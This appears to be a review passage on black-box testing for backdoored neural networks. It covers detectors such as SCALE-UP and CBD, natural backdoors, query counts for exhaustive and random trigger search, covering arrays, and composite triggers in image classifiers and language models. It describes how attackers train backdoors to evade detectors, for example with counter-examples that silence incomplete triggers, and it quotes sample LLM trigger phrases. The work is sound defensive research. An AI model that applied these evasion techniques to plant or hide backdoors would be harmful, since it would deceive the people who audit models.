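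Detection can also get worse when the training classes are imbalanced. In *RPP* (2026), SCALE-UP caught between 45% and 100% of triggered images across ten test settings with balanced classes, with false alarms between 8.5% and 32.3%. At the most extreme imbalance tested, its best detection rate was 67.3%, with 54.1% false alarms. IBD-PSC, a later method that scales the model's parameters instead of the pixels, held up better in the same tests. Le and colleagues count it among the most effective defences, but a tester with black-box access cannot use it because it requires changing the parameters.

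An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can defeat it. Guo and colleagues trained a model to give scaled triggered images their original labels, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, small random noise often stopped that model's trigger from working, so this attack would be vulnerable to the majority vote.

### Counting flips to one label

*An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies something close to plain fuzzing to whole models. The test models, from TrojAI, classified synthetic traffic signs. Half contained backdoors, triggered by either a coloured polygon on the sign or a photo filter. Zhang and colleagues first varied one property of the polygon at a time. The polygon's exact location and shape made little difference to the trigger's success rate, but its size and colour could move the rate anywhere from 0%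 to 100%. They therefore paste squares of a random colour, in nine sizes, at a few fixed locations.

The method counts a flip only if the model's highest output is above a threshold, which helps exclude flips caused by the square hiding part of the sign and lowering the model's confidence. It flags a model when enough squares cause such flips, and otherwise tries another colour. One random colour exposed a backdoored model 54.14% of the time. If the rounds were independent, four would expose 95.6% of backdoored models. Accuracy peaked at four rounds and then fell, because each extra colour also gives a clean model another chance to be wrongly flagged.

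On 288 test models the AUROC was 0.90, against 0.91 for ABS, a detector that inspects the network's internals. Testing took about 22 minutes per model. Most errors came from clean models that responded almost exactly like backdoored ones. The scoring rule may contribute to these errors. Zhang and colleagues say they look for a bias towards one class, but their published algorithm counts any confident flip away from the correct label.

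### What labels, probabilities and margins reveal

Take ten clean images, one per label, and the classifier from the standing example, which gives each correct label 0.93. The tester tries three patches:

- **A blot** hides part of each object. The dog becomes "cat", the truck "car", the deer "horse" and the bird "aeroplane", with 0.50 on the new label and 0.30 on the old one. The other six images keep their labels at 0.60.
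- **A half-matching patch** leaves the ship alone and gives each other image 0.60 for its own label and 0.30 for "ship".
- **The complete trigger** gives "ship" 0.99 on every image.

Spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other labels gives these results:

| | No patch | Blot | Half-matching patch | Complete trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images whose label flips | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
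| Most flips to any one label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Highest average probability of any label | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Average entropy per image (bits) | 0.59 | 2.18 | 1.49 | 0.11 |

A tester looking for entropy spikes would choose the blot, which has nothing to do with the backdoor. Counting all label flips finds the complete trigger but ranks the blot above the half-matching patch. Counting only flips to one label almost rules out the blot, but it gives the half-matching patch a score of zero, the same as no patch. The average probability ranks all three correctly because the probability of "ship" rises on nine images at once.

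The label misses the half-matching patch because a label changes only when another label overtakes it. The margin measures how close that is. It is the score of the current label minus the score of a rival. A tester who sees the softmax probabilities can calculate it exactly, because the sum at the bottom of the softmax formula cancels:

zᵢ − zⱼ = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ)

For the dog photograph, the margin of "dog" over "ship" is about 4.8 without a patch and 0.7 with the half-matching one. It reaches zero where the label flips. Margins also show changes that are too small to see in the probabilities. If a weak match raises "ship" from 0.0001 to 0.001, the entropy barely changes, but the margin over "ship" shrinks by about 2.3. An interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals would hide this change. *MM-BD* (2022) uses a maximum margin statistic to detect backdoored models.

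Even margins show nothing if the backdoor responds only to the exact patch.

### CBD and its guarantee

A tester who sees only labels can still get a graded signal by adding noise many times and counting. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, build a model-level detector on this idea, and it does not need a candidate pattern:

1. Choose one clean image per class that the model labels correctly.
2. Make 1,024 copies of each image with random Gaussian noise on every pixel, and record the share of copies that get each label.
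3. Average these shares over the images and take the largest. Xiang and colleagues call this the local dominant probability, or LDP.
4. Compare the LDP with those of a set of clean models that the tester has trained.

With ten classes, the LDP is 0.10 if every noisy copy keeps its original label. If the noise changes the label to "ship" for a third of the copies of the nine non-ship images, the LDP is 0.40.

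Random noise can reveal a trigger that the tester has never seen. Adding the trigger moves each image to a nearby point where the model predicts "ship". If the trigger withstands noise, the model also predicts "ship" throughout a region around that point. If the trigger is also small, this region extends back towards the clean image, so some noisy copies of the clean image land in it.

The clean models in step 4, called shadow models, share the suspect model's architecture, so the tester needs to know that architecture as well as see the labels. For CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues trained 100 shadow models on 5,000 clean images, though ten models gave similar results. At the usual 5% significance level, the detector raises an alarm when the suspect's LDP exceeds that of at least 95 of the 100 shadow models.

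An alarm is guaranteed, apart from sampling error in the shares, if the trigger satisfies

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any chosen image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The noise has standard deviation σ, and s is the LDP that the model must exceed. The robustness π is the lowest share, for any image, of noisy copies that still get the attacker's label after the tester adds the trigger. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

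The proof starts from the triggered image, where at least a share π of noisy copies get the attacker's label. The clean image is at most Δ away, so at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of its noisy copies get that label too. If this bound is above s for every image, the average share is also above s, and the detector raises an alarm.

With σ = 1.14, the value used for CIFAR-10, and s = 0.5, a trigger with π = 0.90 is certain to cause an alarm if Δ is below about 1.46, and one with π = 0.99 if Δ is below about 2.65. The 3 by 3 patch in the standing example overwrites 27 numbers. If it changes each by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ is about 2.60, so the patch is certain to cause an alarm only if its π is about 0.99 or higher.

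The tester cannot check the condition directly because Δ and π belong to an unknown trigger. But if the detector raises no alarm, the model contains no trigger that meets the condition. The guarantee covers attacks with one trigger and one target label. Xiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the false alarm rate. This limit approaches 5% as the number of shadow models grows, provided that shadow models tend to have higher LDPs than properly trained clean models, as they did on all four of the datasets tested.

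The main comparison used 20 backdoored models for each combination of dataset and trigger. The table gives the share of these models that CBD detected and, in brackets, the share its guarantee covered. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Trigger | GTSRB | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 75% (5%) | 75% (45%) | 50% (5%) |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 95% (80%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (90%) |
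| Blended pattern | 80% (20%) | 80% (75%) | 45% (30%) |

None of the clean models caused an alarm. Neural Cleanse detected fewer backdoors on average and raised false alarms on 20% to 40% of clean models. The guarantee rarely covers ordinary patches because they change a few pixels by a lot, which makes Δ large. Xiang and colleagues detected more backdoors by discarding the highest shadow scores as outliers. Discarding a fifth of the scores raised detection of the BadNets square on CIFAR-10 to 75%, but it also raised false alarms to 25%.

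Noise disrupts WaNet's warping, so CBD cannot detect it, but a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies quickly cut WaNet's success rate while barely affecting accuracy on clean images. The two methods complement each other here, but the vote can reduce accuracy far more, as it did with *FaceHack*'s facial triggers.

### When a clean model looks backdoored

Model-level tests raise false alarms mainly when a clean model has a label so easy to reach that an ordinary patch sends nearly every input to it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such patches in models that nobody had attacked. In one standard ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single label. They found 315 of these natural backdoors in 56 models, at least one in each,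 and attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data.

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a 25 by 25 patch that made a clean bird classifier classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak, which the model had learned to use to tell the two birds apart. Larger patches make such flips easier. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400 of 552 clean models as backdoored.

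Random fuzzing should run into this problem less often than a search that optimises the patch. When Reese and colleagues pasted patches onto the background of traffic-sign images, plain black and random-noise patches had no effect at any size, while optimised patches often worked. Black patches on the sign itself sometimes worked. Even so, in most of the TrojAI rounds they analysed, between 4% and 14% of clean models were misclassified as backdoored by at least half of the competing teams.

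Some detectors try to separate planted backdoors from natural ones by comparing labels within the same model. According to *BEAGLE* (2023), Neural Cleanse flags a model if one label has an exceptionally small trigger with a high success rate. *DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, does the same using only the model's confidence scores, and flags a label whose trigger is unusually small compared with the median. This works if planted triggers are much smaller than natural ones, but Tao and colleagues found a natural trigger a fifth the size of the planted one they compared it with. *Universal Soldier* (2023) also warns that on traffic signs or larger datasets, strong features of a clean class can mislead a model with changes as small as a real trigger.

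Another way to tell natural triggers from planted ones is to compare how reliably they work. Reese and colleagues optimised patches against both clean and backdoored models. Excluding patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, success rates were similar for both kinds of model, and lower than those of planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost every time. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the competition's results. However, the 93.82% patch shows that reliability does not always separate the two.

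Liu and colleagues compare features instead. For a suspected trigger that turns class V into class T, they find the smallest set of internal neurons that distinguishes V from T, and the smallest set that distinguishes clean V inputs from V inputs with the trigger added. If the two sets largely overlap, they discard the trigger because it consists of T's ordinary features. The method removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but missed up to 30% more backdoors. It requires internal activations, which a tester with black-box access does not have.

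That tester can compare the model with clean ones trained for the same task, because a label that is naturally easy to reach may be easy to reach in them too. CBD's shadow models are one such baseline. Xiang and colleagues checked whether a common class causes false alarms by itself. They trained 20 clean SVHN models on balanced data and 20 with 4,400 extra images of one class. The average LDPs were almost the same, at 0.445 and 0.429. Fully trained clean models would make a better baseline, but as *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out, a tester who had one could use it instead of the suspect model.

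## How many queries does exhaustive search need, and how does the number grow with the trigger?

A tester who knows what to look for in the output still has to get the trigger, or something close to it, into an input. Exhaustive search tries every candidate. At 1,000 queries a second, this would take minutes for a small black-and-white patch, less than a minute for one secret word, and about 4,000 years for three secret words, because the number of candidates multiplies with each part added to the trigger.

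### Counting patches

In the standing example, a 3 by 3 patch can sit in 30 × 30 = 900 positions on a 32 by 32 image. If each of its nine pixels is either black or white, there are 2⁹ = 512 patterns and therefore 900 × 512 = 460,800 candidates. A larger patch costs much more, even in black and white:

| Patch | Positions | Patterns | Candidates | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
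| 3 by 3 | 900 | 512 | 460,800 | 8 minutes |
| 4 by 4 | 841 | 65,536 | 55 million | 15 hours |
| 5 by 5 | 784 | 34 million | 26 billion | 10 months |

In full colour, the 3 by 3 patch consists of 27 numbers with 256 possible values each. That makes 256²⁷, or about 10⁶⁵, possible patterns at each position, too many for any computer to try.

The times in the table assume one query per candidate, but a single label change is weak evidence, so the tester needs several clean images. Popovic and colleagues use 32, which would raise the 460,800 queries to 14.7 million. The tester can avoid most of these queries by first trying each candidate on two images from different classes and continuing only if a label changes. Two are necessary because the trigger cannot change the label of an image that already belongs to the target class.

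Exhaustive search needs no extra queries to find the target label. If a patch turns a dog, a truck and a frog into "ship", the target is visible in the output. Popovic and colleagues search each label separately, but only because their method improves a candidate trigger step by step towards one chosen label.

### Counting words

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) have 49,152 and 151,665. The table counts every ordered sequence of secret tokens, or keys, and gives search times, again at 1,000 queries a second.

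| Keys | Vocabulary of 50,000 | Time | Vocabulary of 151,665 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁴ | 50 seconds | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 29 days | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 9 months |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4,000 years | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 110,000 years |

One of Khilar's triggers, "Quartz ledger:", has only two words, but the smaller model splits it into four tokens. That model's vocabulary allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, and querying them all would take 185 million years. Khilar avoids this search by comparing the model's weights with those of a trusted original, which a tester with black-box access cannot do.

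A trigger with k parts and m options for each part has mᵏ candidates. If the order of the parts does not matter, this number falls by a factor of up to k!, which is only 6 for three parts. If the parts have different numbers of options, the tester multiplies those numbers. For example, a black-and-white patch in an image combined with one secret word in a text prompt gives 460,800 × 50,000, or about 23 billion, candidates. Testing them all at 1,000 queries a second would take almost nine months.

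If each part of the trigger gives a partial signal, meaning that it measurably changes the output by itself, the tester can search for the parts separately and add the query counts instead of multiplying them. The patch and the word would then need 460,800 + 50,000 = 510,800 queries, or less than nine minutes. Three secret tokens would take 150,000 queries instead of 125 trillion.

### Random inputs and the 3/p rule

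A tester who cannot list the candidates can send random inputs instead. If each input sets off the backdoor with probability p, independently of the others, then N inputs all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3/p queries. The rule also works in reverse: after N queries without a hit, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N.

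*AEVA* (2021), a detector that uses only predicted labels, also repeats its measurements. A single measurement failed to distinguish a backdoored label from clean ones 47% of the time, so six independent measurements should all fail only 0.47⁶, or about 1%, of the time. Each measurement takes many queries. *AEVA* estimates how the output responds to small changes from 200 samples per estimate and 40 images per class, so one round of estimates for one class takes about 8,000 queries.

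Measured values of p vary widely. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports how often 5,000 ordinary prompts accidentally set off backdoors in language models that use software tools. The rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers, depending on the model, 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word triggers, and 0.1% for five-word triggers. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 300 ordinary prompts for a one-word trigger and 3,000 for a five-word one.

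This tenfold increase is far smaller than mᵏ predicts, probably because the attackers chose the words for their meaning, and related words often occur together in real sentences. Ordinary text is therefore a much better source of candidates for such a trigger than random tokens, but it would not help against a trigger made of unrelated words.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a less encouraging figure. The experiment sampled 512 short texts, without a prompt, from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. This tests whether a model will repeat its own trigger from memory. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. With no working trigger in 512 samples, p is probably below 0.6%, but it could be far lower.

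Chip testers face the same problem with hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. *COVERT* (2026) models triggers that require several events inside a processor, and the probability of those events occurring together ranges from 0.24 down to 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Eleven random tests would give a 95% chance of setting off the easiest trigger. The hardest would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ tests for the same chance, which would take about 200,000 years at 1,000 tests a second.

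### Why cleverness cannot help a blind search

Suppose exactly one of M candidate triggers works, each is equally likely to be the one, and every wrong candidate produces the same result. Then q queries find the trigger with probability at most q/M, no matter how the tester chooses them.

The tester learns nothing from a wrong candidate except that it is wrong, so they could list in advance the candidates to try, in order. This list has at most q entries, and the trigger is equally likely to be any of the M candidates, so the chance that it is on the list is at most q/M. The same limit applies to a tester who makes random choices, because they are picking one such list at random and the limit holds for every list.

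If the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a billion queries would have at most a 1 in 125,000 chance of finding it (10⁹ / (1.25 × 10¹⁴)). To reach a 95% chance, the tester must try 95% of all candidates, or make about three times as many queries as there are candidates if the choices are random and can repeat.

If W of the M candidates work and each input contains c candidates, the limit becomes q × c × W / M. A tester who gets no partial signal can still do better if W is large, meaning that many inexact triggers work, or by raising c.

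Finding a real backdoor can take far fewer queries than blind search. Popovic and colleagues found that 10,000 steps per label were enough for their black-box search. Each step used 32 images, which makes 320,000 queries per label, or 3.2 million for ten labels. For patches on CIFAR-10, the search took about 66 seconds per label on one graphics processor, or roughly 4,800 queries a second, so 1,000 a second is realistic for small classifiers. Large language models would need far more hardware.

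In ten searches of this length, the tester tries about 100,000 of more than 10⁶⁷ possible full-colour patches. A blind search would have almost no chance of finding the exact trigger, yet Popovic and colleagues separated backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers from clean ones perfectly. So either many patches besides the attacker's own must have worked, or results from wrong patches must have guided the search, and probably both.

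### When inexact triggers work

Suppose that the full-colour patch in the standing example works whenever each of its 27 numbers is on the correct side of the midpoint, so any dark red value can replace any other. A random patch in the correct position then works with probability 1 in 2²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million, instead of 1 in 10⁶⁵. About 400 million queries give a 95% chance of finding a working patch, which takes less than five days of testing. If the position were unknown, the search would take over 11 years. If each number had to fall within the correct quarter of its range, the odds would be 1 in 4²⁷, or about 1 in 10¹⁶, and the search would again be infeasible.

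Backdoors in language models respond to some variations of their triggers but not others. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained small add-ons for a language model that classified prompts as attacks or harmless. The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a numbered internet standard. The backdoor also responded to other RFC references, with a mean success rate of 96%, but only 17% for similar references to other kinds of standards. The tester therefore needs only the right token, not the right number or section. In a different base model, the same attack produced a backdoor that responded to almost any opening that began with "per". An exhaustive search of single tokens would find this trigger in about a minute.

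The attacker can avoid this, intentionally or not. Lelle's second trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X". The model still responded when Lelle changed the verb or the ending, but it was sensitive to capitalization and did not respond to any other category of phrase tested. More than one candidate works, but they are all close to a phrase that the tester has no reason to try.

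Two other studies found similar tolerance:

- Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, studied add-ons for models that generate images from text. Most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with similar meaning or spelling, could also set off the backdoor. Their scanner ranks every token in the vocabulary in between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds, and in 99.4% of cases a real trigger token was among the top five. It does this by measuring the add-on's effect inside the network, without generating any images, so it is not a black-box method.
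- *Patronus* (2025) found more of the planted triggers in language models as the number of rounds of its fuzzy search increased, and it also turned up triggers that the attacker had not intended. Triggers that were whole words were harder to find than single tokens, as one would expect if words often consist of several tokens.

### Testing many candidates with one input

A tester can also put many candidates into each input. Suppose the trigger is two tokens that work anywhere in a prompt, in either order. A prompt of 1,000 different random tokens contains 2% of a 50,000-token vocabulary, so it contains both trigger tokens with a probability of about 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. The tester needs about 2,500 prompts on average, instead of billions, and about 7,500 for a 95% chance of including both tokens in at least one prompt. For a three-token trigger, the average is 50³ = 125,000 prompts.

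Instead of relying on chance, the tester can guarantee that every possible pair of tokens appears together in at least one prompt. The tester divides the vocabulary into 100 blocks of 500 tokens and puts two blocks in each prompt. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of blocks, so 4,950 prompts are enough.

The number of prompts is roughly (m/L)ᵏ, where L is the number of tokens per prompt:

| Random tokens per prompt | Average prompts for two keys | Average prompts for three keys |
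|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250,000 | 125 million |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 125 |

If a backdoor responded to its keys regardless of the rest of the input, one query containing the whole vocabulary would find any trigger of this kind. The search needs more queries only because the extra tokens may stop the trigger from working or confuse the model so much that the tester cannot recognise the attacker's behaviour.

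Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested how a trigger's position affects it, but not how surrounding clutter does. They inserted triggers at the start, middle or end of 50 harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that position hardly matters. One attack on a Llama model succeeded 66% of the time with the trigger at the start, 60% in the middle and only 18% at the end. An attack on a Qwen model succeeded 58% of the time at the start and 34% in the middle. A trigger that works a third of the time triples the number of prompts the tester needs, which is manageable. But these were short, readable requests, and the same triggers might fail among 1,000 random tokens.

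Packing helps much less if the keys must be next to each other in a fixed order, as in a phrase. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains about a million ordered pairs of tokens but only 999 adjacent ones. Covering every adjacent pair requires about 2.5 million prompts. Covering every adjacent triple requires about 125 billion, which would take about four years at 1,000 prompts a second.

The tester can use the same trick on images. Instead of pasting one black-and-white 3 by 3 patch, the tester can tile the whole image with copies of it. Each of the 900 positions then shows the pattern or a shifted version of it, which is also one of the 512 patterns. Across all 512 tiled images, every position shows every pattern exactly once, so 512 queries cover all 460,800 candidates. If a tiled image produces a suspicious label, the tester can find the patch responsible in about ten more steps by removing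 half the tiles at a time. But tiling hides the photograph completely and surrounds the true trigger with similar patterns, so a backdoor that needs the patch to stand out against an ordinary picture might not respond.

### Covering arrays

Software testers use covering arrays to fit many combinations of settings into few tests. Each row is a test, each column is a feature of the input, and each entry is that feature's setting. An array has strength t if, for any t features, every combination of their settings appears in at least one test. For three on/off features, the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every combination of settings for each pair of features, while exhaustive testing takes eight tests.

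*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of on/off features. With n tests, a tester can cover as many features as there are ways to choose n/2 (rounded up) items from n − 1. Ten tests can therefore cover up to 126 features, the number of ways to choose 5 items from 9. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) provides software that builds covering arrays.

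The construction covers all four on/off combinations for every pair of features. In the first test, every feature is off. Each feature is on in exactly five of the other nine tests, and no two features have the same five. Any two features are both off in the first test. They are both on in at least one other test, because two groups of five out of nine tests must overlap. Each is also on in some test where the other is off, because the two groups differ but are the same size.

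One test with all 126 features on would find a trigger that only needs two features to be present, so ten tests aren't required for that case. The other tests matter when one feature masks another, because they include each feature without the other. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula gives 20 tests, but 19 of them would be prompts of about 26,000 tokens each, so the array removes only about half of the irrelevant tokens.

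The closest real test of this approach to composite triggers comes from hardware. Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, simulated Trojans in a circuit that encrypts data with a 128-bit key. In the main experiments, the Trojan watched eight of the key bits, and when they matched a secret pattern it swapped encryption and decryption. An attacker can choose among 366 trillion combinations of positions and patterns. The covering arrays needed this many tests:

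| Bits in the trigger | Possible triggers | Tests that cover all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 |

In the reported results, the 17,544 tests set off every eight-bit Trojan between 43 and 272 times. Even the 720 tests designed for six-bit triggers set off every eight-bit Trojan at least once.

Random tests did about as well as the array. An eight-bit pattern appears in a random key with probability 1 in 256, so 17,544 random tests should set it off about 69 times, and Voyiatzis and colleagues counted between 62 and 82 activations. By the 3/p rule, about 770 random tests give a 95% chance of setting it off at least once. Every test sets all 128 bits at once, so not knowing which eight matter adds almost no tests, despite the 366 trillion combinations. The array guarantees full coverage, whereas eleven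 random tests covered 94.92% of the two-bit triggers.

A follow-up paper, *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (Kampel, Kitsos and Simos, 2022), also locates such a Trojan, for triggers of up to eight bits. But unlike testers of neural networks, chip testers can compare every output with that of a trusted implementation, so a single activation is conclusive.

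Researchers have used covering arrays on neural networks, though mainly for purposes other than finding backdoor triggers. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) covers combinations of neuron outputs, which requires access to the network's internals. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a later method combines known objects into composite images so that every combination of a few labels appears. This is close to packing candidate triggers into an image, but the method is meant to test ordinary classification.

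*TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve only a few interacting factors. That is reasonable for accidental faults, but a backdoor's author chooses how many parts the trigger has. Lawrence and colleagues show that each extra part at least doubles the number of tests, even for on/off features. If each part has v possible settings, k parts need at least vᵏ tests, because each test covers only one combination of settings for a given set of parts. For a full-colour patch of nine pixels, that minimum is again about 10⁶⁵.

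## Do composite triggers show nothing until every part is present?

Some composite triggers don't change a model's labels until every part is present, but only if the attacker has trained the model to ignore incomplete versions. Where attackers did little of this training, one part alone often activated the backdoor, on more than 60% of inputs in some image-and-text models. A fuzzer's search can take minutes or months depending on whether incomplete triggers have an effect.

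### What "composite" can mean

Researchers use "composite", "multi-trigger" and similar words for three different designs:

- A composite trigger in the strict sense has several parts, and the backdoor acts only when all of them are present. Each extra part multiplies the number of candidates.
- Independent triggers each activate a backdoor alone. They make the tester's work easier, because random fuzzing should hit one of ten triggers about ten times sooner than it would hit a single one, and one is enough to reject the model.
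- A blended trigger consists of several faint changes to the same input that add up to a strong one.

A tester may not have to find every part of a blended trigger at once, because each faint change may move the output a little by itself. In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) combined a slight warp of the image, a noise pattern mixed in at 0.5% and a small amount of sharpening. The three changes made the model give the attacker's label on 99.96% of CIFAR-10 images. The training also included correctly labelled images with only one of the changes, to teach the model not to respond to one change alone. One change alone still succeeded about 20% to 40% of the time. This is a clear partial signal, since a change with no effect would score about 10% at most on CIFAR-10, although Vu and colleagues interpret the result as confirming that the backdoor acts only when all the changes appear together.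 A tester could therefore look for each change separately, though guessing a particular warp or noise pattern would still be hard.

Blending does help the attacker against input-level detection. STRIP, which flags inputs whose predictions stay certain when blended with other images, measured similar entropies for clean and triggered images. A test that scales pixel values, as SCALE-UP does, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.68 on three datasets. TeCo, which compares how well an image keeps its label under different kinds of corruption, had an AUROC of 0.16 on CIFAR-10. That is far enough below 0.5 that reversing the test would work well, but a tester without triggered images would not know to reverse it.

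Childress and colleagues use "distributed" for another design, in which the attacker scatters the backdoor's logic over several layers of the network. This makes the backdoor harder to find by inspecting the network's structure, but it does not by itself make fuzzing harder, because a fuzzer searches over inputs. If one patch activates the scattered logic, the search takes as much work as it would for any other single-patch trigger.

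### Ordinary objects as the parts

The parts of a composite trigger can be features the model already recognises. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) built a face recogniser that identified an image as a third person when it contained two chosen people, whichever photographs of them were used. One of their object detectors reported a traffic light when an image showed a person holding an umbrella overhead, and a news classifier labelled a text "business" when it moved from sports to world affairs.

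The attack succeeded on 80.8% of test inputs for object recognition, 85.6% for traffic signs, 86.3% for faces and 89.2% for news topics. Lin and colleagues report a lower average, 76.5%, because they also include three object detectors, which were scored on precision instead. Normal accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average. Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small trigger for one label, did not flag either the object or the traffic-sign model. After four days, it had not finished checking the face recogniser's 1,283 labels. ABS, which stimulates internal neurons, missed the backdoor in the object classifier.

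Each part alone is an ordinary photograph, which the model labels correctly. Lin and colleagues observe that an image containing two known objects gets high scores for both labels, but this also happens in clean models and does not reveal the attacker's label. They do not report whether one person's face alone raises the score of the third person, whose label the attacker targets.

An exhaustive search for such a trigger can still be quick because there are few possible parts. Ten object classes form 45 pairs, and four news topics form six. The 1,283 faces form 822,403 pairs, which take about 14 minutes to test at one image per pair and 1,000 queries a second. With three images per pair, the search would take 41 minutes and miss the trigger about 0.3% of the time, if failures on different images are independent. The tester needs a photograph of each person and has to think of testing pairs.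 A label that matches neither person is suspicious, since clean models rarely gave the attacker's label for these images.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) presents a later detector that did find a backdoor of this kind. The backdoor made a CIFAR-10 classifier label a mixture of an aeroplane and a car as "bird", and only "bird" exceeded the detector's threshold for an infected label. The detector examines the network's internal activations, so a tester with black-box access cannot use it.

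Lin and colleagues also found that the model may learn a simpler trigger than the attacker intended. They made poisoned CIFAR-10 images by joining halves of two photographs. When no other training images had a seam down the middle, the model learned the seam as the trigger and largely ignored the objects, and ABS found it easily. To prevent this, they added joined images of a single class with their correct label, so that the seam no longer predicted anything.

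Ordinary data can have the same effect. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) attacked a model that predicts the paths of nearby cars. Another car's position alone made a poor trigger, probably because the training data already contained cars in that position without anything unusual following. The model learned the backdoor much better when the trigger combined a position with a manoeuvre such as braking.

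### Two keys in one prompt

The most detailed evidence on incomplete triggers comes from *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). Each prompt had an instruction, such as "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", and an input, the sentence itself. The trigger had two keys, an ordinary word in the instruction and another in the input. On the Emotion dataset, which has six labels, the complete trigger was meant to make the model answer "joy".

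The training data contained examples with the complete trigger, labeled as the attacker wanted, and counter-examples with missing or misplaced keys, labeled correctly. The table shows how often the model answered "joy". The poisoned share is the number of examples with the complete trigger divided by the size of the original training set.

| Model | Poisoned share | Both keys | Instruction key only | Input key only |
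|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 16.50% | 2.29% | 2.41% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1% | 28.10% | 0.08% | 16.73% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3% | 100% | 1.30% | 1.70% |
| LLaMA-13B | 1% | 70.00% | 17.00% | 4.82% |
| LLaMA-13B | 5% | 99.97% | 1.50% | 0.36% |
| LLaMA-30B | 1% | 50.77% | 0.55% | 39.38% |
| LLaMA-30B | 10% | 100% | 1.19% | 0.36% |

The clean model scores 16.50% with both keys because that column includes sentences that really are joyful. The one-key columns exclude them, so the clean model's 2.29% and 2.41% there are ordinary mistakes.

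With enough poisoned data, one key alone had no visible effect. When 3% of the data was poisoned, LLaMA-7B given one key answered "joy" slightly less often than the clean model did. At 1%, one key alone often activated the backdoor, but which key did so depended on the model. In GPT-J-6B, the instruction key alone activated it 32.94% of the time, and this rate fell to 3.44% when the poisoned share rose to 3%.

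The counter-examples matter even more than the amount of poisoned data. When Huang and colleagues left them out, the input key alone made LLaMA-7B output "joy" on 99.72% of sentences, compared with 99.87% for both keys, so the instruction key made almost no difference. When they added counter-examples with single keys but none with misplaced keys, two keys in the same component activated the backdoor up to 54.21% of the time.

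An attacker who trains the model, as Huang and colleagues assume, can keep adjusting the data until incomplete triggers do nothing. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the complete trigger worked almost every time on five models and three datasets, and incomplete triggers almost never did. More poisoned data does not always make the complete trigger more reliable, though. In LLaMA-30B, its success rate fell from 96.53% with 3% poisoned to 50.27% with 5%, then reached 100% with 10%. An attacker who can only slip a few examples into someone else's training data can't adjust the data as freely, so incomplete triggers are more likely to have some effect.

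These figures count only changed answers, and Huang and colleagues did not measure smaller shifts in the probabilities. The counter-examples train the model to favour the correct answer when a key is missing, which should reduce such shifts but may not remove them. It is therefore unclear whether a tester who can read probabilities would see them shift in response to one key in the best-trained models.

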